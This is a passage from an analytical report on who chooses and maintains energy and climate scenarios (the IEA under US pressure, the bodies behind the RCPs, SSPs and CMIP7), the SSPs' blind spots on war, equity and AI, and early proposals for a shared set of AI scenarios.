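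The timing supports the critics. In April 2024 the agency defended dropping the scenario, but it reconsidered within weeks of the change of US president. There was also a good analytical reason to bring the scenario back, because the US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement made it harder to assume that governments would carry out their climate plans. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason counted, and the agency's account is harder to trust because its explanations for dropping the scenario changed.

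The label "business as usual" was disputed here too. The agency warned before publication that it did not fit Current Policies, because clean technologies are already spreading quickly and their spread slows in that scenario. Eco-Business' *More fossil fuels by 2050?* used the label anyway. Barrasso's staff had also called Current Policies "business as usual" to recommend it, whereas the investors and campaigners of 2019 had used the phrase for New Policies as a warning.

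### The forecasting record

Both sides also cite the agency's record. Climate campaigners point out that renewables, including solar power, grew much faster than the New Policies scenario projected. Muttitt cites studies that found the agency repeatedly projecting stagnation or decline in an industry that was growing exponentially. If annual solar installations grow by 30% a year and a modeller holds them flat, they will be 3.7 times the projection after five years. Muttitt blames groupthink and a conservative modelling approach that fails to capture disruptive technologies.

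Barrasso's staff found that Current Policies had been "fairly accurate" on oil and gas between 2010 and 2019. That test is weak evidence about later decades. The 2018 and 2019 editions put oil demand at 110.5 to 111.5 million barrels a day in 2030, but the revived scenario puts it at only 105 million in 2035. So even without new policies, the agency now expects considerably less oil demand than it did before the pandemic.

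Stated Policies has recently erred in the other direction. The 2024 Outlook raised its estimate of coal demand in 2030 by 6%, and the 2025 Outlook raised it by about 6% again. For gas, the increases were 3% and 7%. In 2024 the agency expected gas demand to peak before 2030, and a year later it expected growth until 2035. Neither side therefore has a strong case, based on this record, for making its preferred scenario the central one.

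### The 2026 Outlook and the threat to leave

Restoring the Current Policies scenario did not satisfy the Trump administration. On 23 September 2026, Wright said the United States would either reform the agency or leave it, and he strongly preferred reform. He wanted the agency to focus on its core mission rather than "scenarios that are more politically popular", according to Offshore Engineer's *US Threatens to Leave IEA Unless Agency Reforms on Climate Issues* (2026).

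The agency published its next Outlook on 19 November and kept Current Policies, Stated Policies and Net Zero as its main scenarios. The IEA's *The Current Policies Scenario* (2026), a web page for the new edition, still listed the United States as a member.

Evans (2026), in *IEA*, reports that the agency's main scenarios changed little from the year before, even though it called the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz the "largest energy shock in history". The agency examined the crisis's possible effects in a separate "additional response" case, in which countries' reactions could make oil and gas use decline faster. This let it publish a lower path for fossil fuels without changing its main scenarios. The agency also says in the Outlook that the world is on course for at least 2.4°C of warming, and that warming would have to reach 1.7°C before returning to 1.5°C by 2100.

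### Choosing the central case

A government that disputes a demand figure has to find a fault in the data or the model, which the agency's analysts can then check. The analysts have no similar way to decide which scenario should come first. The agency could rename New Policies in 2019, or put Current Policies first in 2025, without changing any projections. Yet ministers and investors are most likely to take the first scenario as the expected future.

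A funder can therefore change how people read a report without changing its numbers. Once it has threatened to withdraw, any change in its favour looks like a concession, even if the threat didn't cause it. Any public body that hosted AI scenarios would be open to the same pressure, especially if one government paid much of its budget.

A host could protect itself by publishing rules for choosing, naming and ordering its scenarios before it knows the results. Barrasso's staff praised the US Energy Information Administration, a federal statistics agency, for a similar practice. It always starts from a reference case based on current policies and compares alternatives with it. Such a rule makes quiet changes harder, but it still puts one scenario first, so funders and campaigners would have good reason to fight over the rule.

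## Who produces climate scenarios now that the IPCC does not commission them

The IPCC commissioned its last set of scenarios for climate models, SRES, in the 1990s. Since 2006, researchers have organised the work themselves through several overlapping bodies, with no single host like the IEA and no government vote on the result. This gives the scenarios some protection from the kind of pressure the United States has put on the IEA, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to find out who decided what.

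### The decision of 2006

In 2005, participants at an IPCC workshop in Laxenburg, Austria, discussed what part the IPCC should play in replacing SRES. They considered four roles:

- It could simply assess whatever scenarios researchers published.
- It could list the features it wanted, let independent modellers build the scenarios and then assess them.
- It could coordinate the modellers, so that they all used common storylines and assumptions.
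- It could produce a new set under its own control, as it had with SRES.

Most participants favoured either a list of features or coordination. In *Recommendations on New Emission Scenarios* (2006), an IPCC task group set out the arguments for and against coordination. If the IPCC coordinated the scenarios and later assessed them, people could accuse it of judging its own work. But modellers who agreed on common assumptions would produce more comparable results, and the IPCC was well placed to bring in experts from developing countries. As a compromise, the task group suggested that the IPCC could help researchers set up their own coordinating body.

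In March 2006, 85 experts from 36 countries discussed these options in Seville. A large majority wanted some coordination by either the IPCC or the research organisations. The IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, then proposed what looked like a permanent arrangement, in which a new task group would start work by June, agree with scientists on a joint process and plan a special report on the scenarios (IPCC, 2006).

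Governments agreed to much less when they met in Mauritius that April. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 26–28 April 2006* (2006), the United States argued that the IPCC's credibility as an assessor mattered most, and that the IPCC could not keep assessment separate from scenario development if it developed scenarios with climate modellers. Australia also wanted to limit the IPCC to assessment. Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and most developing countries wanted it to coordinate scenario development. Saudi Arabia considered the existing scenarios sufficient.

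Delegates argued over whether the IPCC might "facilitate" or "coordinate" scenario development. They agreed that the scientific community would develop the scenarios and that the IPCC "may catalyze such work". They approved a single meeting in 2007 instead of a new task group, and money for 50 experts from developing countries and economies in transition to travel to it.

The American argument was sound for organisations, but it was harder to separate the people who built scenarios from the people who judged them. Few researchers understood the models well enough to do either job. The task group had foreseen this, and recommended that different experts do the two jobs unless that made the assessments worse.

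### The test of the lowest pathway

More than 130 people attended the meeting in Noordwijkerhout, the Netherlands, in September 2007 and chose the pathways that became the RCPs. The lowest pathway was the hardest to choose, and the IPCC's *Towards New Scenarios for Analysis of Emissions, Climate Change, Impacts* describes how they handled that choice.

Representatives of policymakers wanted a pathway from the Dutch model IMAGE that ended the century at 2.6 W/m². Published estimates put its chance of limiting warming to 2°C at 50 to 90%, compared with 30 to 80% for another IMAGE pathway at 2.9 W/m². But no comparable model had reproduced the lower pathway, and it relied on bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS), in which power plants burn crops or wood and store the carbon dioxide underground. The meeting accepted the lower pathway on condition that it passed a test.

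The Integrated Assessment Modeling Consortium (IAMC), which IAM researchers had founded to coordinate their scenario work, offered to run the test. The IMAGE team had to review its treatment of BECCS and reproduce the lower pathway with the latest version of its model. At least two other IAMs then had to produce a similar pathway that a review panel considered technically sound. If the lower pathway failed, climate modellers would receive the 2.9 pathway instead. It passed and became RCP2.6.

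The other teams had instructions to include bioenergy and carbon capture, and to avoid geoengineering, dramatic changes in diet or severe economic collapse. Their success was good evidence that the result did not depend on a peculiarity of IMAGE, but much weaker evidence that anyone could build BECCS on that scale. Because the teams had to avoid dramatic changes in diet, their work did not test whether such a change could have replaced some of the BECCS.

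The IPCC still had a role, since its steering committee had to confirm the result of the test. The committee's chairs warned that no institution existed to keep climate modellers, IAM teams and impact researchers in contact, and that success was "by no means assured".

### Who decides, who pays and who can object

| Body | Who takes part | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Governments, and the researchers who write its reports | Holds meetings on what users need and assesses published scenarios |
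| World Climate Research Programme | Climate researchers | Organises CMIP, to which ScenarioMIP belongs |
| ScenarioMIP | Climate, IAM and impact researchers | Decides how many scenarios climate models run and what each describes |
| IAMC | IAM teams | Organises the IAM runs, checks them and selects the markers |
| SSP researchers | Specialists in population, economics, energy and other fields | Write the storylines and update the figures |
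| International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) | Staff of a research institute in Austria | Hosts the scenario databases, registers models and runs an IAM of its own |

These bodies developed around the same group of people. Two of the IAMC's three founders had written parts of SRES, according to *Scenarios*, the 2022 history. IPCC meetings and European research projects then brought IAM researchers together almost every other month for a few years. IIASA created its database to hold the RCP data, and the database became the usual place to store scenarios for IPCC reports.

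The SSPs came out of a series of workshops and journal articles, so they have no official owner either. ScenarioMIP could have used other storylines for CMIP7, but the IAM teams kept the SSPs, largely because they already had detailed figures for them and had little time.

This work has no common budget. The IPCC pays for some meetings and travel from a trust fund, but modelling teams need research grants. *Towards an open model intercomparison platform for integrated assessment models scenarios* (Fujimori, Krey and colleagues, 2025) describes how the main source of money changed. In the 1990s and 2000s, the Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford University coordinated most comparisons between IAMs. The US government supported some of the teams, and others could join if they covered their own costs. By the 2010s, most comparisons came from projects funded by the European Union, and a team usually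 had to belong to the project's consortium to take part.

Anyone can comment when ScenarioMIP opens a draft for review, but its steering committee decides what to change. Governments have no veto. They can argue in the IPCC about how a report presents the scenarios, but only after climate modellers have run them. No single funder can threaten the whole system as the United States has threatened the IEA, although an end to European modelling grants would probably badly damage it.

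### How researchers made the CMIP7 set

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 2023 | ScenarioMIP holds its design meeting in Reading |
| September 2023 | Two webinars present the first ideas |
| Late 2023 | The advisory group of about 80 people reviews a draft |
| May 2024 | Scientists and other users comment in an open review |
| September 2024 | IAM teams begin building the scenarios |
| January 2025 | A journal opens the design paper to public review |
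| February 2026 | IAM teams deliver their data |
| April 2026 | The journal publishes the final design paper |
| September 2026 | Restrictions on using the data end |

At the Reading meeting, researchers from related modelling projects presented the scenarios they wanted, and any participant could propose one. The plan was to publish the design in a peer-reviewed journal and get the World Climate Research Programme's approval (ScenarioMIP, 2023).

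The review rounds produced many comments, but critics had a better chance of changing the scenarios in the earlier rounds. When the journal's public review opened, the IAM teams had already been working for four months. Reviewers could still improve an explanation, but adding a scenario or changing a storyline would have meant repeating some of the modelling. Anyone who wanted a different set of scenarios needed to comment by May 2024, which favoured people who already followed the project.

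Kikstra, Högner and colleagues (2026) report in *CMIP7-ScenarioMIP emissions set and probabilistic climate outcomes* that the IAM teams produced around 90 candidate scenarios. The IAMC's scenario working group organised the checks and the choice of seven markers. Van Vuuren and colleagues write that each marker had to represent its scenario's description accurately, and that representatives of CMIP and potential users discussed the selection.

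The contact list in *ScenarioMIP-CMIP7 IAM quantification* (2026) shows that each of the seven models supplied one marker. This prevents one team's assumptions from shaping the whole set, but it makes the scenarios harder to compare. Medium comes from IMAGE and Medium-to-Low from COFFEE, a Brazilian model. Both scenarios assume a middle-of-the-road society, but part of the difference between them may come from the models rather than the later climate policy. The RCPs had a similar problem. The IAM teams plan to publish data for the scenarios that were not chosen, which would let users see how much the models' results differ.

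From February to the end of August 2026, only registered researchers could use the IAM data, and they could not submit papers based on it until September. IPCC authors could use it in their drafts. The delay gave the IAM teams time to document their work and publish it first.

Climate modellers had to start before they could read a full account of how the emissions were derived. *Documentation for the CMIP7-ScenarioMIP emissions dataset* (April 2026) identifies the version they should use in the first runs, with detailed papers to follow later in the year. PCMDI's *input4MIPs delivery summary ScenarioMIP*, a status page for these input files, lists land-use and greenhouse gas data for the High and Very Low scenarios as available first.

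The ban on publicising the data before September also worked badly. When Pielke Jr. (2026) wrote about the final scenarios in July, registered users, who were best able to answer questions about the numbers, could not respond with their own analyses in the press or on social media.

### The delay from emissions to climate results

The CMIP7 schedule is faster than CMIP6's, which ran from 2015 to 2020 and made much of the impact research too late for the sixth assessment. According to Carbon Brief's *How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science*, CMIP hoped for the first climate data by summer 2026 and recommended that modelling centres publish most of their priority runs by the end of that year. If the centres meet that date, they will have published those runs about 27 months after the IAM teams began building the scenarios. Van Vuuren and colleagues still expect impact researchers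 to have little time before the seventh assessment.

It is also unclear how much time they have, because governments had not agreed when the IPCC would publish that assessment. Researchers had the same problem in 2007, when they asked for at least five to six years between the announcement of the fifth assessment and its completion. Without a date, climate modellers would keep developing their models, and the new versions might need different inputs. Governments can therefore still disrupt the work by leaving the deadline open, even though they no longer commission the scenarios.

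### A small group of modellers

Four of the seven CMIP7 markers come from European teams, in Austria, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, and the other three from teams led from the United States, Japan and Brazil. The much larger database behind the IPCC's sixth assessment is also imbalanced. Fujimori and colleagues report that 937 of its 1,336 scenarios, or 70%, came from model comparison projects, most of them European.

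Individual researchers often have several roles. Detlef van Vuuren sat on the steering committee of an IPCC workshop on scenarios in 2023, led the CMIP7 design paper and is the contact for the team that produced Medium. Keywan Riahi of IIASA was on the same committee, co-wrote the paper and belongs to the team that produced Low. *Scenarios* notes that most leaders of IAM groups have also been IPCC authors. The separation that the United States wanted in 2006 is therefore mostly formal, though this doesn't mean that these researchers judged their own work unfairly.

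Critics also call the models black boxes. An IAM contains thousands of assumptions about costs, technology and behaviour, and even specialists struggle to understand one another's models. According to *Scenarios*, IAMs represent new technology better than changes in lifestyle, and they hardly cover futures without economic growth. Many minimise total costs and discount future ones, so their scenarios tend to postpone some emission cuts and remove carbon dioxide from the air later. Modellers have responded by publishing more of their code and documentation, and the IAMC maintains a wiki that describes the models. Modellers also point out that they could change many of these assumptions without building new models.

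Large databases can make a shared assumption look like an independent finding. Suppose a project runs 20 variants of a policy that relies on BECCS in each of nine models. It adds 180 scenarios to the database, while a researcher who studies a change in diets with one model may add only one. The number of scenarios with BECCS then mostly reflects what the project's organisers requested and their funders paid for, but a reader could conclude from it that BECCS is almost certain to be necessary.

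People outside the field still hold the IPCC responsible for these choices, as President Trump did in May 2026. The IPCC does not formally make them, but specialists have encouraged the mistake. *Scenarios*, for example, explains the 2006 decision in detail but still lists the RCPs and SSPs in a table of "four generations of IPCC scenarios".

### Attempts to open the process

The IPCC has kept trying to improve coordination without producing the scenarios itself. An IPCC document from 2015 recommended regular expert meetings and a group of authors from all three working groups to keep the use of scenarios consistent across the sixth assessment.

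In April 2023 the IPCC held a workshop in Bangkok on how its Sixth Assessment Report had used scenarios. Governments had changed the event from an expert meeting to a workshop, which let them and observer organisations nominate participants. Together with the IPCC's bureaux, they nominated 387 people, and 94 attended, 45% of them from developing countries or economies in transition (IPCC, 2023). The share at the IPCC's 2007 meeting on scenarios had been just over 30%.

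The participants agreed that scenario development should be more transparent and inclusive, but they did not agree on whether to keep the existing framework. The group that was supposed to advise modellers ran out of time and produced a list of topics instead of recommendations. ScenarioMIP met in Reading two months later. Its larger steering committee and its advisory group were meant to bring in more viewpoints, but neither changed who ran the IAMs.

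Fujimori and colleagues propose a more thorough reform, modelled on CMIP. Researchers would submit an idea for a comparison project to a central organisation, possibly the IAMC, which would decide whether to support it. The organisers would then publish a protocol with instructions for every team, and revise it after public comment. Any IAM team could take part and submit results to a common database.

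The database managers would vet each submission. Existing checks compare a scenario's early years with historical statistics and test whether its near-term changes are feasible. For example, a scenario that opens many nuclear plants within a few years would have to be consistent with the plants already planned. The managers also check that the parts add up to the totals. IIASA currently handles model registration, and Fujimori and colleagues suggest making registration an independent function. That seems sensible, because IIASA's own modellers compete with the other teams.

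Members of five of the seven teams that produced the CMIP7 markers helped write the proposal, which gives it a better chance of adoption. The main obstacles it lists as expected are shortages of money and staff, along with large differences in the quality of models. Vetting strict enough to keep out scenarios with basic errors could also exclude the new teams that the platform is supposed to attract. Even good vetting can only catch basic errors. It can't show whether a model's assumptions are right, for example that people will accept BECCS more readily than a change in diet.

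The Scenario Compass Initiative is collecting scenarios for the IPCC's seventh assessment. The IAMC's *Call for scenario submissions to the Scenario Compass Initiative* sets a deadline of 29 September 2026 for submitting scenarios for the first draft of the IPCC's report on mitigation. Teams keep the rights to their data and can share unpublished scenarios with IPCC authors in confidence, but without a guarantee that the report will use them. A scenario must run to at least 2040 to inform the assessment of mitigation, according to the initiative's *Contribution to IPCC AR7*. The organisers particularly want scenarios that explore equity or depart from middle-of-the-road assumptions about society.

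An open call helps only teams that can afford to do the modelling, but many more teams exist than the seven behind the CMIP7 markers. The IAMC (2026) received data from 57 models in more than 30 countries for its first study of national scenarios, and 96 teams have registered. Many of these models probably cover a single country and could not produce a global marker. Their builders could still check whether the global models make realistic assumptions about that country.

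## What the shared socioeconomic pathways leave out

Most studies that use the SSPs rely on their population and income figures, so a gap in those figures affects a lot of other research. Critics have found several gaps, and some of their complaints seem to contradict each other. Political scientists think the SSPs let poor countries grow too fast, while researchers concerned with equity object that climate scenarios keep those countries poor.

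### War and weak government

The SSP storylines mention conflict and failing institutions, but the income figures hardly reflect them. Teams at the OECD, IIASA and the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany each produced these figures with a version of the Solow growth model, in which poor countries catch up with rich ones because copying a technology costs less than inventing it. How fast they catch up depends on education, and the model doesn't include civil wars.

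*On Growth Projections in the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways* (Buhaug and Vestby, 2019) compares the projections with the historical record. In 2013, twelve countries, including Niger, Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, had incomes below $1,000 per person. On average, their incomes per person had grown by 0.1% a year since 1970. In the OECD team's version of SSP3, one of the two most pessimistic storylines, they grow by 3.2% a year until 2100, which would make these countries about 15 times as rich.

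This comparison probably exaggerates the problem, because some countries were still poor in 2013 as a result of several bad decades just before. But Buhaug and Vestby also sorted countries by their income in 1970, and found that the poor ones had since grown about as fast as the rich ones. Fourteen of the 15 SSP projections (three teams, five storylines) nevertheless assume that poor countries will grow much faster than rich ones. The exception is IIASA's version of SSP3, which holds school enrolment rates at their 2010 levels.

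The Congo was richer than Bangladesh in 1970 and much poorer by 2016, after decades of corrupt government and a civil war. Hegre, Petrova and colleagues (2023) point out in *Bias in Economic Models Ignores the Impact of War in Poor Nations* that the OECD projection nonetheless has the country as rich as France by 2100.

In *The ‘conflict trap’ reduces economic growth in the shared socioeconomic pathways*, Petrova, Olafsdottir and colleagues (2023) simulated conflict and growth together, because war slows growth and poverty makes war more likely. Accounting for war lowered expected income at the end of the century by 25% on average across countries, and by more in SSP3 and SSP4. The reduction was 50 to 70% for Afghanistan, Niger, Yemen and the Philippines.

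Even so, war explains only part of the optimism. A 70% loss of income over 80 years is equivalent to growing about 1.5 percentage points a year more slowly. If the twelve poorest countries all lost that much, their projected growth would still be 1.7% a year, far faster than in the past. Buhaug and Vestby list other common causes of lost growth, including swings in commodity prices, bad fiscal policy and political instability.

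Projections of government quality have a similar problem. *Climate futures require politics* (Leininger, Buhaug and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to add the rule of law and effective government to the SSPs. Researchers had calculated these from the existing socioeconomic figures, so a world that grows richer and better educated also becomes better governed. The SSP3 storyline describes decline, but the projected rule of law stagnates or improves slightly. The projected risk of conflict rises in SSP3 and SSP4, but not above the level of recent decades. Leininger and colleagues think researchers therefore probably overestimate how feasible climate action will be. They want models in which politics also responds to climate policy, for example when protests over fuel prices make a government withdraw a policy.

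Some political effects are hard to express in numbers. *From fAIrplay to climate wars* (Pereira, Morrow et al., 2021) describes a workshop where 19 people, three of them fiction writers, invented climate futures while the organisers introduced surprise events. The stories depended on social unrest, trust in institutions, the motivation to cut emissions, and the temptation to relax once a technical fix seems available. Climate scenarios usually exclude all of these. A workshop can't show how much each one matters, but the paper suggests testing them in integrated assessment models.

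Modellers have hardly disputed the criticism of the growth figures. A presentation published by the IAMC (2024) reports that poor countries catch up more slowly in the revised SSPs, and attributes this to lower levels of education in developing economies, not to war. World income per person in SSP3, where war matters most, barely changed in the revision.

Researchers who want to include war can now use conflict-adjusted incomes, which Petrova and Hegre (2024) have put on an IIASA website that hosts extensions to the SSPs. The Peace Research Institute Oslo is also developing projections of governance, conflict and growth in a project called POLIMPACT. But these are optional additions, and a researcher who downloads only the standard figures still gets projections for Congo that leave out civil war.

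### Rich and poor regions

Critics who focus on equity have looked mainly at scenarios that limit warming. Hickel and Slameršak (2022), in *Existing climate mitigation scenarios perpetuate colonial inequalities*, analysed 172 scenarios compatible with 1.5 or 2°C. In these scenarios, people in the Global North (which here includes the former Soviet Union) use an average of 119 gigajoules of energy each in 2100, compared with 52 in the Global South. Africa and the Middle East stay below 30 gigajoules per person for most of the century. The gap between North and South falls below 30 gigajoules per person in only 11 scenarios, and in those the North still uses 40% more.

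*Equity assessment of global mitigation pathways in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report* (Kanitkar, Mythri and Jayaraman, 2024) found similar inequalities in income, energy use and emissions up to 2050 in 556 newer scenarios. Kanitkar and Jayaraman (2025) add in a later policy brief, *Climate Justice and Equitable Futures*, that average world income per person in these scenarios rises from about $14,000 in 2020 to $27,000 in 2050, while sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia, the Middle East and part of the rest of Asia stay below the average. Some regions always fall below an average, so the energy figures are better evidence of inequality.

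Poor countries can grow unrealistically fast in these projections and still remain poor. A country with an income of $1,000 per person in 2013 that grew by 3.2% a year would reach about $3,200 in 2050. Its growth record would be far better than that of most of the twelve countries, but its income would be only about an eighth of the projected world average. Buhaug and Vestby judge the figures as estimates of what could happen, while Kanitkar and Jayaraman judge them as possible goals for governments.

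Kanitkar and Jayaraman trace the inequality partly to how IAMs work. Many of these models cut emissions wherever it costs least. If storing carbon in Asian forests is cheaper than burning less gas in North America, the model uses the forests. Many also use Negishi weights, which count the welfare of rich regions more heavily. Without these weights, a model that maximised the world's welfare would move money from rich regions to poor ones, because an extra dollar helps a poor person more.

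Economists would answer that one region can pay for another's emissions cuts, so North America could finance the forests in Asia. But Kanitkar and Jayaraman note that modellers typically mention such payments only afterwards, and don't require their scenarios to end hunger or poverty. Payments also don't create more land for the stricter 1.5°C scenarios, in which forests and energy crops compete with food and more people are at risk of hunger.

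Governments have also treated scenario results as targets. The IPCC reported that emissions fall by 43% by 2030 in scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C. That figure was the median of 97 scenarios, most of which had reductions between 34 and 60%. At the UN climate conference later that year, governments cited 43% as the reduction needed to meet the 1.5°C goal. Defenders of the scenarios call them realistic descriptions of possible futures, but Kanitkar and Jayaraman reply that this defence fails once governments adopt the numbers as targets. They are right, although the negotiators are as much at fault as the modellers.

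Few of the 556 scenarios came from the Global South. One German model supplied 26% of them, one Austrian model 23%, and Brazil 6%. The IPCC accepted only 1,202 of the 2,425 scenarios that researchers submitted. It required an underlying model and projections to 2100, so a study that divided emissions fairly between countries but stopped in 2050 would not have qualified.

Kanitkar and Jayaraman built alternative scenarios without an integrated assessment model. In one, every country converges on 75 gigajoules of energy per person by 2050 and stays within a fair share of the remaining emissions. For a 50% chance of limiting warming to 1.7°C, Germany would have to reach net zero by 2039. The scenario shows that convergence is compatible with the carbon budget, but not that Germany could meet that date.

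Modellers have accepted part of the criticism. Pachauri, Brutschin and colleagues (2026), many of whom work on IAMs, acknowledge in *Advancing representations of equity and justice in climate mitigation futures* that modelling groups are mainly in Europe, North America and Japan, and that assumptions such as continuous economic growth often go unchallenged. But they think the storylines are also part of the problem. When a storyline doesn't specify how countries share the mitigation effort, modellers default to the lowest-cost division, although they could make fairness a condition.

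Scheifinger, Brutschin and colleagues, another group also mostly from IIASA, found some support for this in 2026. Their paper, *Exploring patterns of distributional justice in global climate change mitigation scenarios*, compared 574 scenarios with five philosophical ideas of fairness and found no sign that the type of model ruled out any of the five. For energy use in housing and transport, between 71 and 94% of the scenarios fitted at least one idea, depending on the sector and the strictness of the test.

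Matching a theory of justice gives limited assurance that a scenario is fair. The most common match was with prioritarianism, the view that improvements for the worst-off matter most. A scenario fits this pattern if one region's energy use rises from 10 to 30 gigajoules per person while another's stays at 120, even though a gap of 90 remains. Most of the matching scenarios were not explicitly designed to be fair. Millward-Hopkins, Saheb and Hickel (2024) had already objected to this kind of exercise in *Large inequalities in climate mitigation scenarios*. They argued that philosophers intended such theories for inequality within nations, and that applying them to world regions is not straightforward.

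### Growth outside the historical range

Welch, the economist who projected emissions from past trends, considers all five SSPs historically implausible because none combines plausible values for population, income per person and emissions per dollar. Average income was about $14,000 in 2020. It reaches $139,000 by 2100 in SSP5, which requires growth of roughly 3% a year for eighty years, and $21,000 in SSP3, which requires roughly 0.5% a year.

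Welch also objects to how researchers grouped their assumptions. A committee paired inequality with low challenges to mitigation and high challenges to adaptation, but an unequal world could just as easily have the reverse. The pairing may lead readers to conclude that inequality itself causes a certain amount of warming.

Someone who wants an ordinary future should be able to find one among the SSP storylines. The SSP designers could reply that they chose the storylines to differ from one another, not to be likely, which is a fair defence of any single storyline but a less convincing one of the whole set.

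Past trends can mislead as well. Welch calls total emissions below 3,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2100 very unlikely without active intervention. To get that low, Welch had to assume extremely slow population growth, extremely slow income growth and extremely fast technical progress, each with about a 1% chance. If these were independent, the chance of all three would be one in a million. Yet the Medium scenario for CMIP7, which assumes no policies beyond those of 2025, comes to 2,814 billion tonnes. Either Medium is far too low, or policy and cheap clean energy have already moved emissions off the trend that Welch extended.

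### Artificial intelligence

The SSPs came out five years before ChatGPT, and their storylines don't deal with advanced AI. SEI, an environmental research institute in Stockholm, summarises a commentary on this gap by its researchers and Fredrik Heintz of Linköping University. They argue that AI could affect every driver in the SSPs and quickly make today's scenarios obsolete.

Some modellers have begun to add AI. Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, put an AI sector into DICE, the economist William Nordhaus's simple integrated assessment model. In their version, data centres add emissions, AI tools reduce emissions per dollar of output, and AI makes the economy larger, which increases energy use. AI also reduces climate damage, for instance through better flood warnings. They compared an AI boom like the earlier one in information technology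 with one like the Industrial Revolution.

| | No AI | Like information technology | Like the Industrial Revolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in income per person in 2100 | 1.8% | 2.1% | 4.1% |
| Emissions in 2100, billion tonnes a year | 61.8 | 76.2 | 111.1 |
| Additional warming in 2100 | None | 0.1°C | 0.8°C |

In the second boom, computing adds about 40 billion tonnes to annual emissions by 2100, and the larger economy adds another 21 billion. To cancel this out, AI tools would have to cut the carbon intensity of the world economy by around 90%. In the milder boom, a 28% cut would be enough.

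These emissions are very high by the standards of the newest climate scenarios. Even the DICE run without AI ends above the 55 billion tonnes in the High scenario, and the Industrial Revolution case approaches the 126 billion tonnes in SSP5-8.5. The comparison is rough because Ye and colleagues describe their totals as greenhouse gases rather than carbon dioxide alone.

Much of the difference probably comes from their assumption about policy. The carbon price starts at $6 a tonne in 2020 and rises by 2.5% a year, reaching only about $43 in 2100. A world whose income doubles every 17 years could afford to do much more. When Ye and colleagues used the model to find the best policy, the Industrial Revolution case reached net zero by 2100. Their high figures are therefore a low-policy baseline, which people could misread as a forecast, as they did with RCP8.5.

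*Artificial intelligence drives divergent emission futures* (2026) covers a shorter period and gives smaller effects. Experts estimated how AI might affect energy systems, and an IAM turned their estimates into emissions under different assumptions about AI growth, climate policy and AI policy. Total carbon dioxide emissions by 2040 ranged from 11% above a baseline without AI to 1.4% below it. At today's rate of about 40 billion tonnes a year, an extra 11% over 15 years is 66 billion tonnes, or less than two years of emissions. AI is therefore unlikely to change the climate much by 2040, but leaving it out of a scenario that runs to 2100 means assuming that it has no effect.

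### The defence that climate models need only global totals

In their paper on the CMIP7 design, Van Vuuren and colleagues call the equity critics' concerns very important, but say the seven scenarios are meant to explore how the main causes of climate change affect the global climate. Climate models respond to total emissions and land use, but not consistently to which region produces the emissions. Questions of justice therefore belong in a later phase, when other researchers combine the climate results with a range of possible societies.

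For the climate models themselves, this is a good argument. Buhaug and Vestby agree that the SSPs suit work on global emissions, because the Solow model performs well for the countries that produce most of the world's output. The countries that emit the most are largely not the ones most vulnerable to climate change. The equity critics also studied the IPCC's large collections of scenarios, which Van Vuuren and colleagues did not design.

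The argument is weaker for impact studies, which belong to the later phase but often take their income projections from the same SSPs. If war cuts Niger's income by 50 to 70%, the standard projection is roughly two to three times the actual figure. A study that uses it may assume Niger can pay for irrigation and flood defences it won't be able to afford. Someone has to correct the income projections before the later phase begins.

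The seven scenarios also raise some questions of fairness. Van Vuuren and colleagues included regional differences in effort for the first few decades, based on what countries are doing now. This makes the scenarios more realistic, but presumably it also means that a rich country doing little today is assigned less effort. The design team was also mostly from rich countries. Nine of the paper's 44 authors list an institution in Africa, Latin America or Asia outside Japan.

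The defence doesn't cover growth or AI at all, because both would change the global totals.

### The same gaps in AI scenarios

AI scenarios leave out many of the same things. The OECD's four trajectories vary only what AI can do. A war over Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made, would appear in them only as slower progress. The British government's scenarios cover much more of society. Their six scored uncertainties include jobs, access to AI and global cooperation, but war, how well governments function and conditions in poorer countries have no separate scores. The economic scenarios by Korinek and colleagues cover only the United States and leave out politics.

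The organisations that produced these scenario sets are also in rich countries. "AI 2027" contains plenty of politics, but it centres on the United States and China. A British focus makes sense in a document for British departments, as does an American focus in a model of American wages, but the results are less useful elsewhere.

In the model by Korinek and colleagues, most workers have cognitive occupations. In a country where most people farm, AI would affect fewer jobs directly, but losing export work such as call centres could still do serious harm. In one of the British scenarios, much of the profit from AI leaves Britain. The same could happen to a country with no large AI companies of its own in any scenario where its businesses use AI widely.

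AI scenario writers who add poorer countries could repeat the mistake in the SSP growth figures by assuming that these countries will adopt AI as soon as it becomes cheap. Hickel and Slameršak cite an estimate that 780 million people have no electricity. Poor countries have had access to many useful technologies since 1970 without catching up with rich ones.

Researchers calculated the quality of government for the SSPs from income. Writers who add politics to AI scenarios would also have to avoid this method, because any country that AI made richer would count as better governed, even if a dictator used the AI to stay in power.

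## Proposals for a shared set of AI scenarios

Each group that writes AI scenarios now decides for itself whether to include war, weak governments or poorer countries. With a shared set, one group would decide this for many users. That would save work and make studies easier to compare, but it would also spread any mistake, as happened with the growth figures in the SSPs.

### What a shared set would be

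A shared set would need five things that most published AI scenarios lack at least in part:

- a small number of scenarios, so that several teams use each one
- common data for each scenario, such as yearly figures for what AI can do, what it costs and how many firms use it
- version numbers, so that readers know which figures a study used
- an owner, who stores the data, answers questions and corrects errors
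- a revision rule, which says when the owner must update the set, for example every year or as soon as a real AI system passes the level that a scenario gives for 2030

Suppose one team studies call centres in the Philippines and another studies software jobs in Germany, and both use version 1.2 of the same scenario. If their results differ, the cause must be the countries or the methods, because both teams used the same assumptions about AI.

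A one-off report may contain excellent scenarios, but nobody has to maintain them after publication. A scientific assessment, such as an IPCC report, reviews existing research and describes how much experts agree. It can use a shared set of scenarios without producing one. Several proposals for AI do not clearly distinguish between assessing research and producing shared scenarios.

### What people have proposed

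The blogger Klee made an early call for an "IPCC report" on AI in *The AGI prediction community needs an IPCC report*, posted around the time the cryptocurrency exchange FTX got into financial trouble. Klee complained that people forecasting AGI kept building their own theories on a small set of facts. The post proposed paying about 15 writers $75,000 each, or about $1.1 million in total, to spend six months assembling common data and models. Maintainers would adjust a model whenever a new technique changed the outlook. Klee's preferred funder was the FTX Future Fund, despite its "very recent financial troubles".

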